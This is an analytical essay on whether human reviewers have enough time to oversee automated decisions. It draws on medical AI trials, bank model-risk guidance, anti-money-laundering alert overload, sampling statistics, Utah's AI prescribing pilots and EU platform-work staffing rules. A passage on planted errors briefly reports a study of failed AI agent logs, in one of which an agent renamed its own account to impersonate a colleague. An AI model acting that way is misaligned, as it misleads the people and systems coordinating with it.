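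The software therefore missed 25 patients, about one in eight of those with the disease. No specialist looks at the images it clears, so the main protection for those patients is the next annual test. The FDA accepted a known error rate in place of a check on each result. Specialists still examine the patients the software refers, who made up 29% of the trial (238 people). In the passenger data units, people also review only the matches, but here the trial measured how many cases the software missed.

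Whether one miss in eight is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. The FDA said at the time that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and specialists would catch 95% of cases but only half the patients see one, the specialists would find about 48 cases. Giving all 1,000 the automated test at a routine appointment would find 87. The software would find more cases than the specialists as long as it is used on more than about 54% of patients. A rule that a specialist must read every image would protect the patients who can get to a specialist but might leave the others untested.

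The company also accepted liability for its system's mistakes, as Abràmoff has argued the maker of an autonomous system should. This seems fair, since a clinic nurse with four hours of training cannot check a retinal diagnosis. It also gives the party that can improve the software a reason to do so.

Such a system will fit awkwardly with Article 14 once the AI Act's duties apply to devices. Nobody at the clinic can judge the image, so people can oversee the system only by watching its results over time, stopping it when something looks wrong, or referring a patient despite a negative result. A doctor could sensibly refer a patient who complains of blurred vision, because the complaint is evidence the software was not given.

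### One radiologist or two

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms need a second reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

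*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier results on workload and detection.

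| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

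Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, a reduction of more than 48,000, and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which is what the researchers had set out to test, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (P = 0.031), though it partly reflects the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, and more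 than two thirds of the improvement would have remained.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline. The AI group did have fewer aggressive interval cancers, but with only 82 and 93 interval cancers in total in the two groups, differences between subtypes could easily be due to chance. The clinical reference service epocrates wrongly concludes that AI-supported *single* reading may replace double reading. The trial kept two readers for the examinations with the highest scores, where a second reader seems most likely to matter.

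The trial also cannot separate the effect of the tiers from that of the marks on the images. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software marked them, because they knew an examination was high-risk, or both. The second explanation would fit the rare-target effect, since a radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 10 has much more reason to expect a cancer. A third group with risk scores but no marks would have helped to separate the two explanations.

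Even so, MASAI is some of the best evidence available for varying the depth of review. It tested the scheme in real screening of more than 100,000 women and followed them up to see what the radiologists had missed. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial does not support leaving outputs unread. It most resembles the mixed scheme calculated for the benefits office, which gives every draft a short look and the risky ones more time. The office could copy the idea, but it would first need a risk score as well tested as the one in Sweden.

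### Performance outside the trial

A trial shows how a product performed with particular patients, equipment and staff, and ordinary clinics may differ in all three. When Google tested a different eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because of bad lighting. The IDx-DR trial had obtained usable images from 96% of patients. Aaron Lee and colleagues later ran seven automated screening systems on images from almost 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Both results are several years old, and today's systems are probably better, but software improvements do not fix bad lighting in a clinic.

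Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the FDA's guidance treats software that detects it and alerts staff as a device. But the health records company Epic had supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic disputed the analysis, partly because hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients. If the model does need adjusting, that is a reason not to rely on one set of results everywhere.

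An independent test of the product found that nurses and doctors who checked every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and that the product raised no alert for two thirds of sepsis cases.

Performance can also change after approval, when a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients. American law lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA on a plan for future software changes, including how it will test them, but such a plan does little to address changes in the clinic. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. However, a missed case of retinopathy may go undiscovered for years, and the patient may never connect it with the test.

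Someone therefore has to keep checking the product after approval, which also takes reviewer time. Suppose a group of clinics screens 10,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have retinopathy, with software as accurate as in the IDx-DR trial. The software clears about 8,200 patients, including 126 who have the disease. A specialist who rereads the images of 500 cleared patients, chosen at random, can expect to find about 8 missed cases, or about 14 if the software's sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 77%. Chance could easily hide that difference in any one year. With 2,000 rereadings, the expected numbers are 31 and 56, so the drop is much easier to detect, and the specialist still does only a fifth of the work of reading every patient's images. A manufacturer could detect such a drop sooner by pooling results from many clinics, although the pooled figure might hide a single clinic with a faulty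 camera.

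## Financial model-risk guidance: checking the model and not each decision

A bank can test its software more easily than an eye clinic can, because it learns within a few years which borrowers stopped paying. American bank regulators have relied on this kind of test since 2011.

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued their current advice, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

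### How much testing a model gets

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce estimates. A credit score qualifies, but a spreadsheet sum or a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone under 18, does not.

A bank considers a model's inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the gaps in its data. The bank also judges the model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally count as riskier. The same formula could be highly material when a bank uses it to decide on $20 billion of mortgages and immaterial when the bank uses it to choose which customers receive a brochure.

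A bank may need only to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and notice if changed conditions make it material. A blanket verification mandate allows no similar reduction in oversight.

Material models get more rigorous validation, which has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. They might ask whether a model built on ten years of rising house prices can predict anything about a fall. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether performance declines as customers, products or markets change.

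Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need leaves no time for this, the agencies suggest informing the relevant people of the model's limitations, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A shortage of validators should therefore lead banks to use the model more cautiously rather than rush its approval.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", in which experts analyse the model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A validator whose bonus depends on the head of lending would probably lack independence. The agencies do not list time as a requirement, although they expect a bank's procedures to specify the resources for monitoring and control.

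An office outside banking would need its own definition of risk. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses and errors in the bank's accounts. When a bank wrongly refuses a borrower, it loses only the profit on one loan. Under this definition, a model in the benefits office that wrongly ended people's benefits might rank as low-risk, because each mistake saves money. The office would have to judge materiality by the harm to claimants.

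### What changed in 2026

The 2011 guidance already contained effective challenge and the same three parts of validation. It also called for banks to review every model at least once a year, whereas the new text sets no interval. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulator had told small community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models annually. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based. A yearly review of every model is a small blanket mandate, so dropping it gives validators more time for the models that matter most. But it also removes one of the few expectations that an outsider could check from the review dates alone.

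The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models or activities create unusual risk. Non-compliance by itself brings no supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk, but an examiner who finds an untested model has to show more than the missing test. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. Without penalties, the guidance depends on a bank's self-interest, which gives the bank more reason to test a model that could lose it money than one that treats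 customers unfairly.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore does not cover the kind of software that invents citations or drafts benefit letters, but it still applies to credit scores that use other kinds of AI. In April the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for the excluded systems. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", after a recent executive order.) Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may also adjust human involvement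 to the system's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the number of decisions it makes. A high volume could justify more human involvement because the system can do more harm, or less because reviewers have less time for each decision.

Under this framework, which is not enforceable either, a bank may consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a system's risk. That is reasonable if the oversight works, but a bank could lower a system's classification by adding a reviewer who signs everything. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, but it doesn't say how long that took.

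### Stricter versions in Britain and Canada

Britain's equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Canada's is *Guideline E-23* (2025) from OSFI, the federal regulator of banks and insurers.

| | SR 11-7 (US) | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
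| In force | April 2011 to April 2026 | Since 17 April 2026 | Since 17 May 2024 | From 1 May 2027 |
| Aimed at | Banks generally | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Firms approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| AI | No specific rules | Generative AI and agents excluded | Included if it meets the definition of a model | Included |
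| Low-risk models | Lighter validation | Identify and watch | Lighter validation | Possible exemption from full requirements |

The British definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a system that writes text. In a letter to the finance minister, deputy governors Breeden and Woods describe the principles as technology-agnostic and say they intend to build on them in 2026. The PRA (2025) had discussed applying them to AI with 21 firms the previous October. In April 2026, the same month the American agencies loosened their guidance, the PRA extended SS1/23 to banks' stress-test models. Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, considers this a real tightening.

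Both countries' regulators want banks to rate a model by its inherent risk, before any controls, so a bank cannot move a model to a lower tier by promising that staff will read its outputs. This is a better rule than the OCC's for AI, because it gives banks no reason to add a nominal reviewer. The PRA also expects validators to reassess each model's tier independently, which addresses a bank's incentive to save money by rating its own models as low-risk.

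OSFI comes closest to asking about capacity. Under its guideline, institutions should be able to show that they have the resources to govern their models soundly, so a supervisor could compare the validators' hours with the number of models they have to test. OSFI also mentions excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model, and Green makes a similar argument about government algorithms.

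### Two million decisions in 400 hours

Suppose a credit model makes two million decisions a year and validators spend 400 hours on it:

400 × 3,600 seconds / 2,000,000 = 0.72 seconds per decision

That is less than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged per denial. But the validators check the formula and do not claim to read each application. If they find a flaw, correcting it helps every applicant it affects. If they instead spent six minutes on each file, 400 hours would cover 4,000 files, or one in 500.

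Some faults also can't be seen in a single file. Suppose the model predicts that 6% of self-employed borrowers will default, but only 4% do. A loan officer who follows 100 of these borrowers expects six defaults and sees about four, a gap that could easily be chance. A validator with records of 10,000 expects 600 defaults and finds about 400. If one default doesn't make another more likely, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 50. The validator can conclude that the model is too harsh on the self-employed. The loan officer would probably never suspect it, because each refusal looks reasonable when the applicant has an irregular income and a score just below the limit.

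At six minutes per check and 400 hours for validation, validating a model takes less time than checking every decision only if the model makes more than 4,000 decisions. For a model that makes 500 a year, checking them all would take 50 hours. Validation also needs outcomes to compare with the predictions, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly refused nearly all self-employed applicants, the bank would collect hardly any evidence of the mistake.

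Suppose a scanning error turns one applicant's income of $52,000 into $5,200, and the model refuses the loan. Validators testing the model would not find this error, because the model gave the right answer for someone who earns $5,200. A person who compared the application with the payslip would quickly notice the mistake.

Validators can find out how common such errors are. The PRA expects banks to check the quality of the data that goes into a model, and if one file in 1,000 has a wrong income, a check of 5,000 files should turn up about five. But the bank cannot tell from the error rate who the other 1,995 or so affected applicants are. Comparing every file with its payslip to find them would take more than 33,000 hours, at a minute each. If the bank refuses 30% of applicants, checking only the refusals would take 10,000 hours and would still find everyone who was refused because of such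 an error.

Showing refused applicants the income figure that the bank used would be cheaper, since they know what they earn. American lenders already have to give the main reasons for a refusal. Applicants would have to catch errors that have already harmed them, which is Green's objection to appeals in general, but checking one number is much easier than challenging an algorithm. In Europe, where the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, a bank will also need someone who can overrule the score once the applicant points out the mistake.

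### Alerts that analysts read one by one

Banks do examine individual cases when they look for money laundering. Software flags unusual activity, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report cash transactions automatically. An analyst examines each alert and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. A report casts suspicion on a particular customer, so there is good reason for a person to look at the case first. Even so, one bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

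Reliable figures on false alerts are scarce. People in the industry often say that at least nine in ten are false, but usually cite no traceable source. One of the better counts comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, which surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of the other 24 may still have been genuine, because one report can cover several alerts and an analyst can wrongly dismiss a real case. A report does not prove a crime either, and among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

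A bank can oversee the alert software as a model too. Validation matters because an analyst never sees the transactions that the software fails to flag, and cannot stop a bad threshold from producing thousands of useless alerts. But SR 26-2 excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a model, so the most basic alert systems may not count as models.

### How large fines can make reports useless

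Analysts who rarely find a real case may start to dismiss alerts too readily (the rare-target effect). The threat of a fine makes them less willing to dismiss alerts. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows mathematically how large fines can lead a bank to file so many reports that they stop being informative.

In the model, a bank handles a transaction that is money laundering with probability α. The bank can pay a cost m to examine the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of suspicion that is right with probability δ. It can then file a report at a cost c. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine F. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

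Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A bank that reports only high signals reports 18 of the 20 crimes and 98 of the 980 legal transactions. The other 884 transactions include two crimes, so each has a 0.23% chance of being one. If the government uncovers 1% of unreported crimes, the expected fine for not reporting one of these transactions is 0.0023 × 0.01 × F. When a report costs $100, the bank starts to report everything once the fine exceeds

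$100 / (0.0023 × 0.01), or about $4.4 million

The government investigates each report in proportion to how likely it is to involve a crime, so it looks much less closely at each one when the bank reports everything. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 transactions | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 116 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern a crime | 15.5% | 2% |
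| Chance that the government uncovers a reported crime | 69% | 9% |
| Crimes prosecuted, of 20 | 12.4 | 1.8 |

The authorities receive nearly nine times as many reports and prosecute about a seventh as many crimes. They would do just as well if the bank examined and reported nothing, and that would avoid the cost of the reports. A fine can also be too small. If examining a transaction costs $10, the bank will not examine it unless the fine is at least $120,000.

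Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering does more harm, because the government would then investigate harder, which already makes an unreported crime riskier for the bank.

American data from the time fit the theory. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But a few national totals cannot rule out other causes, such as prosecutors turning to different crimes.

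Stronger evidence comes from *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which used detailed Italian data on inspections and report quality. It found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This contradicts the idea that any pressure on banks dilutes their reports, but it is consistent with the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it.

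*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) notes that policy in the United States and Europe has since moved from fixed reporting rules towards a risk-based approach. The number of reports still kept rising at first in most countries, but in the Netherlands it fell and the reports became more informative, perhaps because Dutch regulation relies more on cooperation and less on sanctions.

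### From reports to approvals

Signing every AI draft has the same defect as reporting every transaction. If caseworkers sign all 1,000 drafts without reading them, a signed draft is as likely to be wrong as any other, so a manager learns nothing from the signature. But the bank in Takáts's model reports everything because fines for missed crimes are too high, whereas caseworkers sign everything because signing takes little effort and the penalty for a missed error is too low or too unlikely to meet the earlier condition for real checking.

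Raising that penalty can therefore help at first and then backfire. Suppose caseworkers can refer doubtful drafts to a senior colleague. Each referral takes $20 of staff time to write up and frees the office from the penalty. As before, a full check costs $6 and catches 90% of errors, 2% of drafts are wrong, and one missed error in ten comes to light. If the penalty for each error traced is below about $3,500, the office does best by signing drafts unread. Between about $3,500 and $68,000, it does best by reading them. Above that, it does best by referring every draft unread, and the senior colleague receives 1,000 referrals a day with nothing to show which drafts are doubtful.

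Several assumptions in Takáts's model fit AI drafts poorly. It is hard to establish later what a bank suspected at the time, which is one reason nobody punishes unnecessary reports. The evidence behind an AI draft, such as a payslip, is usually still in the file, so an auditor can count careless referrals as well as missed errors. Caseworkers can explain what worries them, so their referrals carry more information than the bare reports in the model. Takáts also treats banks as honest informants who gain nothing from the crime, whereas an insurer can profit from wrongful denials that its reviewers miss.

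The model also has no limit on reviewer capacity. The bank can always pay to examine another transaction, so the right fine is enough to make it do so. No fine can make a caseworker check every draft properly with 108 seconds for a six-minute check. If the penalty rises while the staff stays the same, referring drafts unread becomes the only safe way to clear the queue.

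## Sampling, staffing duties, workload caps and limits on volume

If penalties cannot create review time, a rule-maker who wants real checks has to change the quantities in Naito's condition, V × L ≤ C, under which the review time needed cannot exceed the time available. The benefits office has 1,800 minutes a day for drafts that need 6,000. Sampling, staffing duties, workload caps and limits on volume could close that gap.

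| Measure | Effect on V × L ≤ C | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only some of the V items need a check | Fully check 300 of the 1,000 drafts |
| Staffing duty | C rises | Employ 17 caseworkers instead of five |
| Workload cap | Nobody may shorten L to clear the queue | At most 60 drafts per caseworker per day |
| Limit on volume | V falls | At most 300 AI drafts a day |

### Clinical trials stopped checking every entry

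In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy measurements from patients' medical records into the sponsor's database. For decades, drug companies paid monitors to travel between hospitals and compare every entry with the original record. This blanket check, called source data verification, was very expensive.

Regulators had never clearly required sponsors to check every entry in a trial's data. In 1996 the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6, allowed "statistically controlled sampling" of the data. Many sponsors checked everything anyway, probably because they did not want to have to explain an unverified entry to an inspector. In 2013 the FDA encouraged sponsors to visit hospitals less, analyse incoming data centrally for odd patterns, and concentrate on what matters most, such as patients' consent and the trial's main outcome. The European Medicines Agency published similar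 advice that year. The 2016 revision of ICH E6 told sponsors to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach to monitoring", and the 2025 revision keeps oversight proportionate to risk.

Full source data verification, which checks every entry in a clinical trial against the original records, had led to few corrections. Nicole Sheetz and colleagues examined 1,168 trials in 2014 and found that staff had corrected 3.7% of entries after first recording them, but only 1.1% because of source data verification. In 2012 Catrin Tudur Smith and colleagues had studied whether such corrections changed the result of one pancreatic cancer trial. The hazard ratio for survival was 1.18 with or without full verification. But the odds ratio for tumour response, which depends on a doctor's reading of scans, fell from 2.45 to 1.67 after verification. The researchers thought that having an independent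 committee reread the scans would have been a cheaper way to detect this difference.

These studies measured what full checking added, but they didn't test what happens when sponsors stop. A 2021 Cochrane review combined two experiments that compared risk-based monitoring with extensive visits. Serious problems were about equally common under both (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.3). This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that risk-based monitoring could still cause a moderate loss of quality.

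The main objection to copying this in a benefits office is that a trial estimates an average over hundreds of patients, which a few random errors barely change. But a benefit decision concerns one family, and if their benefits are wrongly terminated, an overpayment to another family doesn't compensate them.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample can at least show how common errors are among the drafts that nobody reads. Suppose a caseworker fully checks n randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean checks the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%.

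The bound hardly depends on the total number of drafts, so an office that produces a million drafts needs a sample of about the same size as one that produces 10,000. This makes sampling attractive for an office whose volume is growing. But the rule assumes that the checker never misses an error. If caseworkers catch only a share d of errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If they catch half, for example, 500 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is below 1.2%.

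Utah has a pilot with stages of about these sizes. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has issued first prescriptions for acne creams to adults in the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

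If the physicians found no errors, the first stage would put the error rate below 3% and the second below 0.6%. A 0.6% error rate is probably acceptable for a cream that may irritate the skin, but it would be too high for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The pilot excludes oral drugs.

A clean record is unlikely, though. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Suppose they disagree with 4% and every disagreement is an error, which is a harsh assumption because two good doctors can disagree. The physicians would then find about 4 errors among the first 100 patients and 20 among the next 500. The upper bounds on the error rate would be about 9% and just under 6%. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the number of patients to review but mentions no error rate that would stop the pilot from moving to the next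 stage, so the rule is incomplete.

The bound also applies only to patients like those in the sample, treated by the same version of the software. The weekly samples are meant to detect changes. At 20 prescriptions a week, one week without errors would only support an upper bound of 15% on the error rate. But if an update raised the error rate to 5%, physicians who catch every error in their sample would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three weeks.

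Federal law may be a bigger obstacle than statistics. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The software works partly from photographs of the patient's face, so it seems to fail the first of the four criteria for exempt software.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, met more resistance. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software may renew that class on its own. Physicians then review a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately makes sense because software that handles blood pressure tablets well may do badly with antidepressants.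 Finding no errors in the 250 renewals would put the error rate for that class below 1.2%. About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless recommended suspending the program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). One of the board's worries was that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Reviewers checking a sample of renewals would miss this problem if they looked only at whether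 each one followed the guideline. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Dinsmore reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal, which might be too little to fund a real review of every one. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds, even if the company spends nothing on anything else. Reviewing only one renewal in ten would give the doctor up to 16 minutes for each review.

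### Planted errors and confidence scores

An office can measure the software's error rate with a random sample, but to measure how well reviewers catch errors, it needs to seed some drafts with known ones. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that add images of weapons to scans of real passengers' bags and then show screeners whether they caught the fake. Forty seeded drafts a week would take about four of the benefits office's 150 review hours. If a caseworker missed a seeded error, the software would have to withdraw the draft before the letter went out.

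Caseworkers may catch seeds more often than they catch the software's own errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a model from the study of software faults. Some cases are hard for everyone, so the software errs more often on them and the reviewer misses more of those errors. The chance that an error gets past both is therefore

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

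The covariance is positive when the software and the caseworkers tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the office's drafts are simple. The software gets 0.5% of those wrong, and caseworkers miss 5% of the errors. In the complicated half, the software gets 3.5% wrong and caseworkers miss 35% of the errors. If the manager spreads seeds evenly over both halves, caseworkers miss 20% of them, which suggests that they also miss four of the software's 20 daily errors. They actually miss about six, or 31%, because most of the software's errors are in the complicated half.

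Ghanem proposes measuring how far a checker shares the builder's blind spots by dividing the second miss rate by the first, which gives about 1.6 here. A ratio of one means the two fail independently. A caseworker who reads the AI's draft before forming a view will probably have a higher ratio, since the draft influences what looks normal. The office could lower the ratio by placing more seeds where the software errs most, but it first needs a random sample to find those places.

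Confidence routing reduces reviewers' work by sending them only the outputs with low confidence scores. The savings vary by system. In one study, people had to review 29.6% of cases with one system and 39.2% with another to reach the same reliability. The benefits office can fully check 30% of its drafts, which is just enough for the first system but not the second. A law requiring review of the least certain 30% of outputs would therefore hold different products to different levels of safety.

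Confidence is also a poor signal when the software is sure of a wrong answer, as the planted errors in financial tables showed. Contradictions in the software's records might be a better signal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the complete logs of 95 failed tasks by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one log, an agent told to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An independent checker could look for such contradictions and send those cases to a person. However, the study covers only failures, and if successful tasks contain contradictions just as often, the checker would overwhelm its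 reviewers with false alarms.

### Enough people, by law

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and unlike the AI Act, it addresses the number of overseers. Article 10(2) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. The overseers need competence, training and the authority to override a decision, and the law protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Article 10(5) adds a narrow blanket rule that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also give the worker written reasons.

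Together, these provisions come close to giving every serious decision a reviewer with enough time to review it. However, Article 10(2), which requires enough people for oversight and for an evaluation at least every two years, does not clearly cover the staff who decide about individual accounts under Article 10(5). On a narrow reading, a platform could employ many analysts for its evaluations but too few people to decide on account closures, and those people would lack the overseers' protection against dismissal. A court could also read "oversight" to include account decisions, which would make much better sense of the law.

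"Sufficient" isn't defined as a number, but an inspector could calculate one. Suppose software flags 1,200 accounts a week, and a reviewer needs half an hour per account to read the file and hear the driver's side. The platform then needs 600 hours of review a week, or 20 people reviewing for 30 hours each. If it has ten, its coverage ratio is 0.5, and it has to explain how ten people do the work, or it can flag fewer drivers.

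The case for spending this time is strong if many of the flags are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The true share of wrongful deactivations could be lower, because the survey was more likely to reach drivers who got their accounts back than drivers who lost them for good. Even if only one in ten deactivations were wrongful, checking them would find five times as many errors per case as checking the benefits office's drafts.

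It is too early to say whether the duty works. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline. In 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for delays with a directive on whistleblowers. Some unions also warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

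Enforcement may be difficult even after that, because workers' representatives are supposed to take part in the evaluations and some platforms have none. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell cite a January 2026 German ruling that a delivery area run purely through an app cannot have its own works council.

The main objection to staffing duties is that hiring enough reviewers doesn't ensure that they review carefully. Cigna could have hired 75 more doctors and still had them sign denials in batches. A duty to employ enough reviewers needs some evidence of what errors they catch, which could come from planting known errors in their cases.

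### A hundred slides a day

American law goes further for technologists who look for cancer cells under a microscope. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories were missing cervical cancers because overworked technologists, often paid per slide, rushed through Pap smears. Congress responded the next year by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments.

Under the resulting rules, one person may screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where that person works, and must spend at least eight hours screening 100 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Laboratories may not treat the maximum as a target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each technologist, based on performance, and reassesses it at least every six months. Before the laboratory reports results, a senior colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical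 cases that a technologist found negative, including some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients.

A daily cap of a hundred slides per technologist prevents the fast signing that makes blanket mandates fail. A technologist who finishes a hundred by noon cannot take on a second hundred that day, so the laboratory gains little from rushing. Inspectors can check daily totals as easily as signatures.

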